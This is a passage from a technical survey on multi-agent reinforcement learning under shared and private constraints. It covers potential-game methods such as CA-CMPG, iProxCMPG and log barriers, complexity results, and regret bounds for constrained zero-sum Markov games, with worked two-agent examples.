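*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* extends the approach to agents that each have their own constraints, whose costs may still depend on what the other agents do. Each agent updates its own multipliers from its own observations. The sequence of policies again converges to a feasible nonstationary Nash equilibrium.

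Suppose, for example, that the limit in the two-agent game applies only to agent 1, so agent 2 incurs no penalty, and that the solver returns (2,2) whenever that pair is an equilibrium. When agent 2 plays action 2, agent 1 prefers action 2 to action 1 as long as 4 − λ₁ is at least 2, so λ₁ rises to 2. The agents then alternate between (2,2) and (1,1) and again earn 3.5. The stationary equilibrium p = 1/2, q = 1 has the same multiplier and average cost but yields only 3, because agent 2 still plays action 2 in the half of the rounds in which agent 1 plays action 1.

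## Learning a Nash equilibrium in potential games

Agents that need one fixed product policy can't use a sequence that alternates between policies. In a Markov potential game with a shared constraint, they can instead keep improving their own rewards without leaving the feasible set. An agent that raises its own reward raises the potential function Φ by the same amount, so Φ increases until no agent can gain much. The agents don't need to know Φ or use multipliers for the joint problem, which are unreliable because of the duality gap. The methods differ mainly in how closely the agents must coordinate as they improve their rewards.

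### Taking turns

The method of Alatur and colleagues, coordinate ascent for constrained Markov potential games (CA-CMPG), requires the most coordination. The agents start from a feasible joint policy and repeat three steps:

- Each agent computes a feasible response to the others' current policies whose reward is within ε/2 of the best possible.
- The agents compare how much each response would raise the reward of the agent that computed it.
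- If the largest gain exceeds ε/2, that agent switches to its response and the others keep their policies. Otherwise the method stops.

The first step is a constrained Markov decision process, which a linear program or a multiplier method can solve.

The method stops within 2nH/ε rounds for n agents and H steps, if each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Any joint policy can be reached from the starting one by replacing one agent's policy at a time. Each replacement changes Φ by as much as it changes that agent's total reward, and this change is at most H. Φ can therefore never exceed its starting value by more than nH. Every switch raises Φ by more than ε/2, so there are fewer than 2nH/ε switches. When the method stops, no computed response gains more than ε/2, and the best feasible response is at most ε/2 better than the computed one, so no agent can gain more than ε by switching to another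 feasible policy. With ten agents, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the bound is 4,000 rounds, each with ten single-agent problems to solve.

The responses must be exactly feasible. Suppose a solver with a small tolerance returns p = 1 and q = 0.51 in the two-agent game, where the cost is 0.51, above the limit of 1/2. Either agent could restore feasibility by playing action 2 slightly less often, but that would lower its reward. No feasible response improves the reward, so the method stops at an infeasible policy.

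*Computing Nash Equilibria in Potential Games with Private Uncoupled Constraints* (Patris, Stavroulakis et al.) calls CA-CMPG centralized because an authority has to decide which agent switches policy. Agents must also keep their policies fixed while the others compute. They have to reveal the size of their gains, but not their reward functions.

### How the start decides the equilibrium

CA-CMPG finds an equilibrium, but not necessarily one that maximises Φ. The table shows where it ends in the two-agent game when the agents compute exact best responses and ε is 0.05.

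| Start (p, q) | Reward at the start | What changes | Final reward | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | nothing | 3 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 2.67 | one agent drops to 0, then the other | 3 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.75 | one agent rises to 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 2.88 | one agent rises to 0.833 | about 3.067 | 0.5 |

From (0.5, 0.5), either agent would gain 0.25 by always playing action 2. Whichever agent the tie-break selects uses up the whole cost allowance, so the other then has no feasible improvement. The agents reach the best equilibrium, p = q = 1/√2, only if at least one of them starts at exactly that probability.

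The tie-breaking rule sometimes matters as much as the starting point. At p = 1 and q = 0 the reward is 2, and either agent can raise it to 3 alone. If agent 1 switches, the agents end at (0, 0) with no cost. If agent 2 switches, they end at (1, 0.5) and use the whole allowance.

The result also depends on the tolerance. With ε = 0.1, the method stops immediately at (0.3, 0.3) because the first gain is only 0.03. This is an approximate equilibrium, although two successive switches would have raised the reward by 0.33.

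### Learning the transitions

If the agents don't know the transition probabilities, they must estimate their gains by running the policies. Alatur and colleagues use enough runs to bring every estimated reward within ε/8 of its true value with high probability, and they require each computed response to be within ε/4 of the best feasible response. Agents switch only when the estimated gain exceeds ε/2, which implies a true gain above ε/4, so they switch fewer than 4nH/ε times. When they stop, the true gain from a computed response is at most 3ε/4, and the best feasible response adds at most ε/4, so no agent can gain more than ε by switching to another feasible policy.

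The number of samples depends on how the agents may explore. With a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state, joint action and step, the number of samples is of order

n|S|H⁸ Σᵢ|Aᵢ| / (ε³ζ²) + n²H⁴/ε³,

up to logarithmic factors, where ζ is the margin in the strong Slater condition. The first term counts the samples for solving the single-agent problems, and the second counts those for estimating the gains. The factor 1/ε³ comes from about 1/ε rounds with about 1/ε² samples each. An earlier turn-taking method for unconstrained potential games has the same dependence on ε, but no factor 1/ζ² and a lower power of H. Alatur and colleagues attribute the difference to the requirement that every response be feasible.

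Without a simulator, the agents can learn only by acting, and they may want every policy they try along the way to be feasible. The bound then becomes

n|S|²H¹⁰ Σᵢ|Aᵢ| / (ε⁵c²) + n²H⁴/ε³.

Here c is a margin of at most ζ. Whenever an agent starts to explore, it must already have a policy that keeps the cost at least c below the threshold while the others follow their current policies. In the two-agent game, always playing action 1 is such a policy, with c = 1/2. Halving ε multiplies the leading term by 32, whereas it multiplies it by 8 when a simulator is available.

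Both bounds depend on the sum of the agents' numbers of actions rather than the product. They apply to only one constraint because the single-agent solvers that Alatur and colleagues use can't handle more.

### Tests of CA-CMPG

Alatur and colleagues tested the method with known transitions on two small problems. The first was the grid crossing, in which two agents had six steps to reach a target worth 10 points, with a collision limit of 0.1. In 20 runs starting from a policy without collisions, the agents' possible gains fell to zero while the expected cost rose to about 0.1. Solving the dual problem directly could instead produce a policy under which the agents always collided once.

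The second test was a congestion game with eight agents, four actions, two steps and two states, one safe and one unsafe. An agent's reward grew with the number of agents that chose the same action, so the agents had an incentive to choose the same one, preferably D. But if more than half chose the same action in the safe state, they all moved to the unsafe state, where rewards were much lower. If more than half chose the same action at the first step in the unsafe state, they incurred a cost of 1, and the constraint threshold for this cost was 0.5. Alatur and colleagues report that the agents split evenly between C and D at the first step in the unsafe state, and that all would have chosen D without the constraint.

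This split doesn't follow from the stated numbers. The game started in the unsafe state half the time, and the cost could arise only in that state at the first step, so the expected cost could never exceed 0.5. The constraint as described excludes no policy. The experiment may have used a different threshold or counted the cost differently. The grid test doesn't have this problem and is better evidence, though only for two agents.

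### Moving at the same time

Competing firms may be unwilling to take turns or report their gains. Jordan and colleagues therefore designed iProxCMPG for independent learning, in which each agent sees only the state and its own actions, rewards and costs. All agents update at the same time.

This is possible because the gradient of Φ with respect to agent i's policy equals the gradient of agent i's own reward. If every agent takes a small step along its own gradient, the joint policy takes a step along the gradient of Φ, even though no agent knows Φ. The same works for the shared cost C, because each agent can estimate how C depends on its own policy. However, Φ can be nonconcave and C nonconvex, so simple gradient steps may not lead to a feasible solution.

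iProxCMPG replaces the problem with a series of easier ones. Given the current joint policy πₜ, the next one approximately maximises

Φ(π) − ‖π − πₜ‖²/(2η)

subject to

C(π) + ‖π − πₜ‖²/(2η) + β ≤ α.

The squared distance ‖π − πₜ‖² is the sum of the squared changes in all action probabilities. The update is called a proximal step because this penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one. If η is small enough, the penalty outweighs any unfavourable curvature, and the problem has a single solution that gradient steps can find. Including the distance in the constraint also makes the feasible set convex. The small number β tightens the threshold, so an exact solution always satisfies the original constraint with some slack.

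In the two-agent game, with p and q as the variables, a suitable penalty is 3[(p − pₜ)² + (q − qₜ)²]. If β is small enough to ignore, exact proximal steps from p = q = 1/2 move both probabilities to 0.631, 0.691 and 0.706, approaching the best equilibrium at 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. From the same start, CA-CMPG ended at a reward of 3 because one agent used the whole allowance before the other could move.

On the curve pq = 1/2, exact proximal steps can stop only at p = q. Each step solves one problem for all agents together, so the same multiplier must apply to both agents, and on the curve their multipliers are equal only at p = q. This point is Rosen's normalized equilibrium. The outcome still depends on the starting point, since agents that both start below 1/3 move down to zero.

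### Switching between reward and cost

To solve each proximal problem, the agents take K smaller steps. Before each step, they estimate the current cost. If the estimate is at most the tightened threshold plus a tolerance, each agent follows the gradient of its own reward. Otherwise, each follows the gradient that lowers the cost. The tolerance shrinks as the steps continue. A further term pulls every agent back towards its part of πₜ. All agents switch at the same time because they observe the same costs.

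At the end, the agents draw one of the later steps at random from those with an acceptable cost, and use the policy from that step as πₜ₊₁. They must all draw the same step, because a combination of policies from different steps can be infeasible. For example, the joint policies (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5) are both feasible, but if agent 1 
uses its policy from the second and agent 2 uses its policy from the first, the result is (1, 1), which is infeasible. The agents can agree on a random seed in advance to ensure that they draw the same step, and they don't need to exchange messages during learning.

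The agents also still coordinate by all running the same algorithm, which Jordan and colleagues acknowledge as implicit coordination. They must use matching settings too, because if their step sizes differed, their updates would no longer add up to the gradient step analysed in the proof.

The convergence theorem assumes that the initial policy is strictly feasible, that the starting distribution covers every state the agents can visit, and that a uniform Slater condition holds. Under this condition, from any strictly feasible policy, some policy satisfies the proximal constraint with a slack of at least ζ, even after the distance penalty. The condition holds in the two-agent game with ζ = 1/14, but fails in the earlier example of two square regions that touch at one point, because the available slack shrinks to zero near that point.

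With exact gradients, the method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps, since it solves about 1/ε² proximal problems and each takes about 1/ε² steps. About 1/ε² problems are enough because a long proximal step raises Φ substantially, and this can't happen too often. At least one proximal step must therefore be short, and the policy it leads to is nearly optimal for each agent given the others' policies.

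If the agents estimate gradients from their own runs, they need on the order of 1/ε⁷ samples in total, so halving ε multiplies the number by 128. Actions that an agent almost never tries make these estimates very noisy, so every action must keep a small minimum probability. The agents then need about 1/ε³ steps per proximal problem, and about 1/ε² runs per step to estimate the cost. Jordan and colleagues compare this with an independent method for unconstrained potential games that needs 1/ε⁵ samples, and they leave open whether constraints must require this many more.

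The theorem guarantees only that some policy during the run is an approximate equilibrium in expectation, but the algorithm returns the last one. Policies tried during the run may also exceed the threshold. All agents must face the same cost, since each has to judge whether the constraint currently holds. If their thresholds for that cost differ, they can agree to use the strictest. Agents with different costs would need a new method.

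### Tests with a pollution tax and an energy market

Jordan and colleagues tested the sampled version on two games in which competitors would be unlikely to coordinate. In the first, two, four or eight factories repeatedly chose clean production with a profit of 2 or dirty production with a profit of 4. If any factory chose dirty production, all of them paid a tax of 4 in the next round. Clean production meant low output, so the shared constraint enforced a minimum total output by limiting clean choices. Each clean choice had a constraint cost of 1, and the expected total cost could be at most 12. The factories could meet this constraint only if some of them polluted, which triggered the tax.

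In the second game, small producers chose how many units of electricity to sell, from zero to four, and demand depended on past supply and on chance. Each unit also added 1 to a system cost, and the expected total cost could not exceed 16.

In both games, Φ levelled off. The factories approximately met the output requirement, and the producers respected their limit on average. Jordan and colleagues describe the results as constrained Nash equilibria, but their plots show only Φ and the cost. Φ should level off at an equilibrium, but a direct test would compute how much each agent could still gain from a feasible deviation.

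### Staying feasible with a logarithmic barrier

A newer method by Jordan and Kamgarpour needs no common random draw and keeps every policy feasible during learning. It applies only to potential games in which the agents choose once and each agent's reward is concave in its own strategy. The two-agent game qualifies, but Markov games with several steps generally don't.

Each agent adds a barrier to its reward uᵢ and follows the gradient of

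uᵢ(x) + ν Σⱼ log(αⱼ − Cⱼ(x)),

where x is the joint strategy and ν is a small positive weight. The logarithm falls to −∞ as a cost approaches its threshold, so the barrier pushes the agents back before they reach it. Since everyone adds the same barrier, the new game is again a potential game, and simultaneous steps again amount to one gradient step on its potential. The agents also shorten their steps as the slack shrinks, so that no step can use up more than half of it.

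In the two-agent game with ν = 0.1, agents that start at p = q = 1/2 settle at about 0.658, with a reward of 2.98. At such a point, agent 1's gradient is zero:

3q − 1 = νq/(1/2 − pq).

Agent 1 could still raise p by (1/2 − pq)/q before reaching the threshold, which would increase its reward by (3q − 1)(1/2 − pq)/q. This gain is exactly ν by the equation above, so the agents stop at a 0.1-approximate equilibrium. With ν = 0.01, they settle at about 0.703 and earn 3.08. As with the proximal steps, they can settle near the curve only in the middle, because the barrier penalizes both agents at the same rate per unit of cost, ν/(1/2 − pq).

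Jordan and Kamgarpour set ν = ε and prove that at least one of roughly the first 1/ε³ policies is an ε-approximate equilibrium, compared with 1/ε² for similar games without shared constraints. The extra factor of 1/ε comes from the short steps near the threshold. They assume exact gradients and leave noisy estimates to future work. Noise matters for safety because an agent that misjudges the remaining slack can cross the threshold.

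They tested the method on a two-player cooperative task and on a network in which five players each chose how much traffic to send along their own path, with capacity limits on two shared links. In both tests, every strategy produced during learning was feasible, and the amount each player could gain by changing only their own strategy fell to zero. Unlike the plots for iProxCMPG, the plots of these gains show the distance from equilibrium directly.

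Agents need even less coordination if each agent's constraints involve only its own strategy, as they would if the modeller replaced pq ≤ 1/2 with separate limits on p and q. Patris and colleagues study static potential games of this kind, in which each agent can use its own multipliers. Their method subtracts μλ² for every multiplier λ to keep it from growing too large. For a constraint violated by g, the best multiplier is g/(2μ), so the total penalty is g²/(4μ), which is small for small violations but grows quickly as they get larger. After on the order of 1/ε⁶ steps, the agents reach an approximate equilibrium that may violate each constraint by up to about ε. The proof relies on convex constraints, since otherwise the agents could get stuck just outside the feasible set.

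### When the potential is only approximate

Few Markov games have an exact potential function. Even if the agents play a potential game in every state, the Markov game as a whole may not be a potential game, because the agents' actions also influence the next state. *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires only that an agent's gain from changing its policy differ from the change in Φ by at most some number. The paper calls this number α, but α is the cost threshold here, so we call it ω.

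Every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has such a function for some ω, but we learn little about the game when ω is large. For teams whose members' rewards deviate slightly from a common goal, Guo and colleagues prove a bound on ω proportional to the deviations. For a class of congestion games, their bound is inversely proportional to the number of agents, but each agent's reward in that model is too, so the bound does not shrink relative to the rewards.

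Das and Eksin's *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential* adds shared constraints to these games. If at least one policy is feasible and Φ is continuous, a policy that maximises Φ among feasible policies is an ε-approximate constrained equilibrium for every ε > ω. As with an exact potential, the result requires no Slater condition, and the proof is the same apart from the error ω.

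Their learning method again has the agents take turns switching policies, with discounted rewards and unknown transitions. The agents estimate their gains from simulated runs, and the one with the largest estimated gain switches if that gain exceeds ε/2. Its true gain is then more than ε/4, so Φ rises by more than ε/4 − ω. Φ is certain to rise only if ε is at least 4ω. For smaller ε, a switch could lower Φ, and the agents might cycle through the same policies.

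For ε > 4ω and rewards between −1 and 1, the number of rounds is at most

4n(ω + 2/(1 − γ)) / (ε − 4ω).

With two agents, γ = 0.9 and ω = 0.1, this gives 268 rounds for ε = 1 and 1,608 for ε = 0.5. For ε = 0.4 or less there is no guarantee. The method also assumes a feasible start and an efficient solver for each single-agent problem. (Anyone who implements it should allow the solver a failure probability 16 times smaller than the paper specifies. With the published value, the bound on the total probability of failure comes to 8δ instead of the intended δ/2.)

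The condition ε > 4ω can be stricter than necessary. Suppose agent 1 earns an extra 0.05 whenever the two agents choose the same action, and agent 2 loses 0.05. The original common reward is then a potential with an error of at most 0.05, so the theorem covers only ε > 0.2. But (1,1) is still an exact equilibrium, and agents that start there will stay there.

Agents no longer need to take turns in approximate potential games without constraints. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) describes a method in which they all update after every interaction. Das and Eksin's method is still turn-based, and extending simultaneous learning to shared constraints would require a way to keep the agents from violating them.

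### Finding a feasible start

All the methods for shared constraints above need a feasible starting policy, and iProxCMPG and the barrier method need one with slack. CA-CMPG can't recover from an infeasible start, even one that looks easy to fix. At (2,2) in the two-agent game, either agent could satisfy the constraint by playing action 2 only half the time, but this would reduce the reward from 4 to 3, so the method would reject the change and stop.

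Alatur and colleagues describe two cases in which a feasible starting policy is easy to find. In the first, there is only one constraint. The agents ignore their rewards and minimise the expected cost as if one controller chose all their actions. This problem has an optimal deterministic policy, so each agent can play its own part of it. If the expected cost of this policy exceeds the threshold, no feasible policy exists. The calculation requires a known model, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

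The agents could avoid these joint actions by reducing the cost independently, but this may fail. Suppose the cost is 0 at (1,1), 0.6 at (2,2) and 1 otherwise, with a threshold of 0.5. If the agents start at (2,2), neither can lower the cost by changing its action alone, although (1,1) is feasible. Jordan and colleagues point out that finding a feasible policy may require the global minimum of such a cooperative problem, and they know of no independent method that is guaranteed to find it.

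In the second case, the agents have separate states with independent transitions, and every cost is a sum of terms that each depend on one agent. With one constraint, each agent minimises its own term. With several constraints, Alatur and colleagues have each agent minimise its largest expected cost, and they state that the result must be feasible if a feasible solution exists. That claim is wrong even for one agent. Suppose a robot is always in one of two rooms and may spend at most 20% of its time in the first and at most 90% in the second. Spending 15% of its time in the first room is feasible, but minimising the larger of the two costs makes the robot divide its time equally, which breaks the first limit.

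A linear program with a separate occupancy measure for each agent avoids the mistake. The total costs are jointly linear in these measures, so the program finds a feasible product policy whenever one exists. Its size grows with the sum of the agents' state-action pairs, so it stays manageable with many agents.

With several constraints, the general problem is NP-hard even for two agents and one step, a result that Jordan and Kamgarpour trace to a 1986 paper by Witsenhausen. A problem about graphs shows why. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another, and deciding whether a graph has a clique of size k is NP-complete. Let each agent pick a vertex at random, subject to two requirements:

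- Both agents pick each vertex with the same probability.
- The two vertices they pick are joined by an edge with probability at least 1 − 1/k.

If the graph has a clique of size k, both agents can pick a vertex from it uniformly and independently. They pick the same vertex with probability 1/k, so their vertices are joined by an edge with probability 1 − 1/k. Conversely, a 1965 theorem by Motzkin and Straus implies that two agents who pick independently from the same distribution can't reach this probability unless such a clique exists. A fast method for finding feasible policies would therefore also be a fast way to determine whether the graph has a clique of size k.

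The problem remains difficult if both requirements are loosened slightly. When the largest clique has fewer than k vertices, the probability that the agents' vertices are joined is at most 1 − 1/(k − 1), so a small enough loosening doesn't change which graphs qualify. A common signal removes the difficulty, because the agents can take any edge and toss a coin to decide who picks which end. Both agents then pick each vertex with the same probability, and their vertices are always joined.

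In applications, a feasible starting policy may be obvious, such as leaving all the robots parked. But a very cautious start can determine the result. In the two-agent game, agents that start by always playing action 1 stay there under CA-CMPG, iProxCMPG and the barrier method (apart from any exploration), and never find the better equilibria on the curve. If several feasible policies are available, it is therefore worth running the method from more than one and comparing the results.

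## Learning when two agents compete under constraints

In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss. Such games rarely have a useful potential function, so the methods for potential games don't apply. Without constraints, however, they are among the easiest games to solve.

We turn the running example into a zero-sum game by having agent 1 pay agent 2 the reward in the table. Agent 1 then chooses p to minimise the payment 3 − p − q + 3pq, and agent 2 chooses q to maximise it. We leave out the limit on pq for now.

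### Why zero-sum games are easy without constraints

Agent 1 can minimise its worst-case payment v. It pays 3 − p if agent 2 plays action 1 and 2 + 2p if agent 2 plays action 2, so it minimises v subject to 3 − p ≤ v and 2 + 2p ≤ v. The solution of this linear program is p = 1/3 and v = 8/3. Agent 2 can solve the dual program, which gives q = 1/3 and guarantees it a payment of at least 8/3.

The two guarantees are always equal, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. Every equilibrium therefore has the same payment, called the value of the game. If there are several equilibria, each agent can pick its policy from a different one, and the resulting pair is still an equilibrium.

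Working backwards from the last step with such programs also solves two-agent Markov games with a finite horizon in polynomial time, as *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) notes. Agents can also learn an approximate equilibrium from experience. Earlier guarantees made strong assumptions about how quickly the agents reach every state, but *Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2026) assumes only that one policy reaches every state quickly.

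Games between two competing agents remain tractable under constraints if neither agent's feasible set depends on the other's policy. For example, in *Robust Chance Constrained Complex Zero-Sum Games* (2026), each agent has its own linear constraints, and a pair of dual optimisation problems characterises the equilibria.

### When one agent must copy the other

Now suppose agent 1's constraint requires p = q, so it must play action 2 exactly as often as agent 2 does. Agent 2 has no constraint. Given agent 2's strategy, agent 1 has only one feasible choice, so an equilibrium occurs whenever agent 2's strategy is a best response to agent 1 playing the same strategy. The equilibria are therefore the same three as in the cooperative game without its cost limit. Their payments are 3, 8/3 and 4, so the game no longer has a single value.

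The same trick works for any symmetric two-agent game, where swapping the agents' roles swaps their rewards. If agent 2 receives its reward from the original game and agent 1 must copy agent 2, the equilibria of the constrained zero-sum game are exactly the symmetric equilibria of the original game. Finding these equilibria is PPAD-hard, like finding Nash equilibria in general.

*Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) proves hardness with a similar construction. One agent chooses a vector x to minimise x·(Dy + c), where D is a matrix and c a vector, and the other must choose y = x. The objective is linear in each agent's choice, which is the simplest case of a convex-concave problem (convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's). The constraints are linear too, so finding a feasible pair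 is easy, and each agent always has a feasible response. Finding even an approximate equilibrium is still PPAD-hard.

The problem is hard because each agent's own constraints depend on the other agent's choice. Copying leaves no slack, but *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) shows that the problem remains hard even with a small margin, at least with many agents. It considers two opposing teams with n agents in total, where each agent's reward is a sum of rewards from two-agent games. Without constraints, linear programming solves these games. When agents have their own constraints, finding even a correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard if the slack and the permitted error are of order 1/n.

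Jordan and Kamgarpour also credit the hardness of convex-concave games to *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020), but its hardness result is for games with shared linear constraints and objectives that are neither convex for the minimiser nor concave for the maximiser. Such a game may have no equilibrium. If one agent chooses x to minimise (x − y)² and the other chooses y to maximise it, with both numbers between 0 and 1, the minimiser wants to match the other's number and the maximiser wants to move away. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore look for points where neither agent can gain much by a small move, and prove that finding one is PPAD-complete. They state that convex-concave problems remain solvable under their constraints.

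Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that min-max optimization with nonconvex objectives remains PPAD-hard even without coupled constraints, when each agent's feasible set is fixed regardless of what the other does.

### Why shared convex constraints are easier

If p = q were a shared constraint, neither agent could deviate alone, so every pair with p = q would be an equilibrium. Suppose instead that the agents share a budget. Each use of action 2 costs 1, and their expected costs may add up to at most 1/2, so p + q ≤ 1/2. The feasible pairs form a triangle, which is convex.

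An equilibrium then solves a variational inequality. Let F(p, q) list the direction in which each agent's loss grows:

F(p, q) = (3q − 1, 1 − 3p).

The task is to find a feasible pair z such that F(z)·(z′ − z) ≥ 0 for every feasible pair z′. Any solution is an equilibrium, because the inequality also holds for pairs z′ in which only one agent has changed its choice. Efficient methods exist if F is monotone, meaning that (F(z) − F(z′))·(z − z′) is never negative. Here this product is always zero, because one agent gains what the other loses. Convex-concave objectives always give a monotone F.

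When each agent has its own constraints, the set of permitted z′ depends on z, so the problem becomes a quasi-variational inequality. Bernasconi and colleagues show that solving such inequalities is PPAD-hard, even if F is monotone and the constraints are linear.

In the budget example, the solution is p = 1/2 and q = 0, with a payment of 2.5, but there are other equilibria. Any point with p + q = 1/2 and p between 1/3 and 1/2 is an equilibrium, because both agents would like to use action 2 more often and neither can. The payments at these equilibria range from 2.5 to 8/3. So a game with a shared constraint can have an equilibrium that is easy to compute but no single value.

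The order of play now matters too. If agent 1 commits to its policy first, it chooses p = 1/2, uses up the budget and pays 2.5. If agent 2 commits first, it chooses q = 1/4, agent 1 responds with p = 1/4, and the payment is 2.6875. Committing first is therefore an advantage here, which it never is in an ordinary zero-sum game. Tsaknakis, Hong and Zhang (2021) show in *Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints* that finding the best first move is NP-hard in general, even with shared linear constraints and a strongly convex-concave objective. Someone modelling an attacker who moves first and a defender who responds therefore can't rely on the easy case above.

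It also doesn't cover shared constraints that are not jointly convex, such as a limit on the product pq. McMahan notes that finding a feasible policy under anytime constraints remains NP-hard even with zero-sum rewards, because feasibility doesn't depend on the rewards.

### A learning algorithm with a regret bound

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study a Markov game that belongs to the easy case. The agents play T episodes of L steps each. Agent 1 has states X and actions A, agent 2 has states Y and actions B, and neither can affect the other's state. Let d₁ and d₂ be their occupancy measures. The expected payment in episode t is

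uₜ(d₁, d₂) = Σ d₁(x, a) d₂(y, b) rₜ(x, y, a, b),

where the sum runs over pairs of states and actions at the same step. The shared constraint is C₁(d₁) + C₂(d₂) ≤ α, so each agent's expected cost depends only on its own behaviour.

Independent transitions help here in the same ways as in other games where agents have separate states, and additive costs make the shared constraint linear. Together, these assumptions turn the Markov game into a convex-concave problem with jointly convex constraints. If the agents shared a state, their flow equations would act much like the constraints in the hardness proofs, where each agent has its own constraints that depend on the other agent's strategy.

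The payment functions rₜ are adversarial, meaning they can change arbitrarily between episodes. The agents see each one only after the episode. The costs may also vary, but only randomly around a fixed average. If an adversary could choose the costs as well, no algorithm could keep both average regret and average violation small, even for one agent facing a fixed opponent.

#### Penalizing both agents

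An ordinary Lagrangian would add λ(C₁ + C₂ − α) to the payment. That would penalize agent 1 for using the budget but reward agent 2 for it, since agent 2 wants the total to be high. Ding and colleagues instead use a generalized Lagrangian that charges each agent for its own cost:

- Agent 1 minimises V·u(d₁, d₂′) + λC₁(d₁) + D(d₁, d₁′)/η.
- Agent 2 maximises V·u(d₁′, d₂) − λC₂(d₂) − D(d₂, d₂′)/η.

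Here u and the costs come from the previous episode, and d₁′ and d₂′ are the previous occupancy measures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D penalizes large changes, which makes this a mirror-descent step. Without the flow equations, the step would multiply each entry of d₁ by exp(−η(Vr̄ + λc)), where r̄ is the average payment for that state and action and c is its cost. Before each step, the algorithm mixes a small uniform term into the previous measures so that no entry becomes zero.

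The multiplier then rises by the amount by which the new measures exceed the budget, or falls by the amount they leave unused, but never below zero:

λ ← max(0, λ + C₁(d₁) + C₂(d₂) − α).

Since V = L√T, the effective weight on cost is λ/V. In the budget example, agent 1 is willing to stop at p = 1/2 when this weight is 1. With one step per episode and T = 10,000, λ must reach 100, which takes 200 episodes if the agents exceed the budget by 1/2 in every episode. The bound on violation follows from how λ changes. It rises by each excess and never falls by more than the unused budget, so the total net excess is at most the final λ. If the effective weight stays bounded, that total is at most of order L√T, apart from errors in the estimated transitions.

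#### Optimism about the transitions

The agents don't know their transition probabilities. Each agent counts how often each action led from one state to another and considers every transition model close to these frequencies. For a state-action pair with N visits, the permitted distance is

√(2m log(T|A||X|/δ)/N),

where m is the number of possible next states and δ is the permitted probability of error. Four times as many visits halve the distance. An agent updates its estimates only when its visits to some pair have doubled.

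The algorithm searches over policies and models together by using occupancy measures d(x, a, x′) that also record the next state. Each measure determines both a policy and a set of transition probabilities. An agent may choose any measure whose transition probabilities lie within the permitted distance. This is optimistic, because the agent acts as if the most favourable plausible model were true. With high probability, the true model is among the candidates, and so the search doesn't exclude the equilibrium.

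### What the bound says

Let (d₁\*, d₂\*) be a constrained equilibrium for the total payments over all T episodes. Ding and colleagues define

Regret(T) = Σₜ [ uₜ(d₁ᵗ, d₂\*) − uₜ(d₁\*, d₂ᵗ) ],

Violation(T) = max(0, Σₜ [ C₁(d₁ᵗ) + C₂(d₂ᵗ) − α ]),

with the costs observed in each episode. If some joint policy satisfies the constraint with slack, both quantities are, with high probability, at most of order

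(|X| + |Y|) L √(T(|A| + |B|)),

up to logarithmic factors. The strong Slater condition is unnecessary, since Rosen's theorem guarantees an equilibrium here. The growth with √T is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors, but the dependence on the number of states may not be.

Suppose each agent has ten states and two actions, and an episode lasts five steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is then 20 · 5 · √(4T) = 200√T, or 200/√T per episode. Payments per step lie between 0 and 1, so regret can't exceed 5 per episode, and the bound is informative only when T exceeds 1,600. The per-episode bound falls to 2 after 10,000 episodes, 0.2 after a million, and 0.1 after four million.

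The violation is a net total, so unused budget in one episode offsets an excess in another. An alternating run like the one that refuted the bounds of Chen, Ma and Zhou would therefore not be a counterexample here.

A more serious weakness of the regret is that it compares each agent only with one fixed equilibrium. In the zero-sum version of the two-agent game, with a budget too large to matter, the equilibrium is p = q = 1/3. If either agent plays it, the payment is 8/3 whatever the other does, so the regret is zero for every pair of policies. It is zero even if the agents always play (2,2), although agent 1 could cut its payment from 4 to 2 by switching to action 1.

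Proofs for mirror descent usually allow any fixed comparison policy, but the theorem doesn't state its bound for every feasible comparison pair. If the bound did hold for every such pair and the payoffs stayed fixed, the average of the occupancy measures over all episodes would be an approximate equilibrium. This guarantee would not cover the policies of the last episode.

The algorithm also requires competing agents to cooperate a great deal. Each agent's update uses the other's current occupancy measure, and both must apply the same multiplier.

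### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers improve on parts of this result, but none of those below gives a learning guarantee for zero-sum Markov games with a shared limit on expected costs.

Etesami's method for agents with separate, unknown transitions doesn't require them to share policies. Each agent sees only its own states, actions and payoffs. The average regret against any fixed policy falls like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, which is a stronger guarantee than a comparison with one equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, this regret bound implies that the agents' average occupancy measures approach a Nash equilibrium. But the method doesn't include cost constraints, and enforcing them with a shared multiplier would bring back some of the communication it avoids.

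For a single agent, *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) gives a much stronger safety guarantee. With high probability, the agent satisfies its constraints in every episode, while its regret grows more slowly than T. The agent must start with a policy known to satisfy the constraints with some slack, and it first uses this policy to search safely for one with more slack.

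This result could be useful for games in which the agents have separate states and each agent's cost depends only on its own behaviour. To each agent, an opponent that keeps learning amounts to changing rewards. If both agents used the method, both would stay within their limits, and their average behaviour should approach an equilibrium, provided the regret bound also holds when rewards react to the agent's earlier policies. The method alone would not be enough for a shared budget, because one agent's safe policy can become unsafe when the other uses more of the budget.

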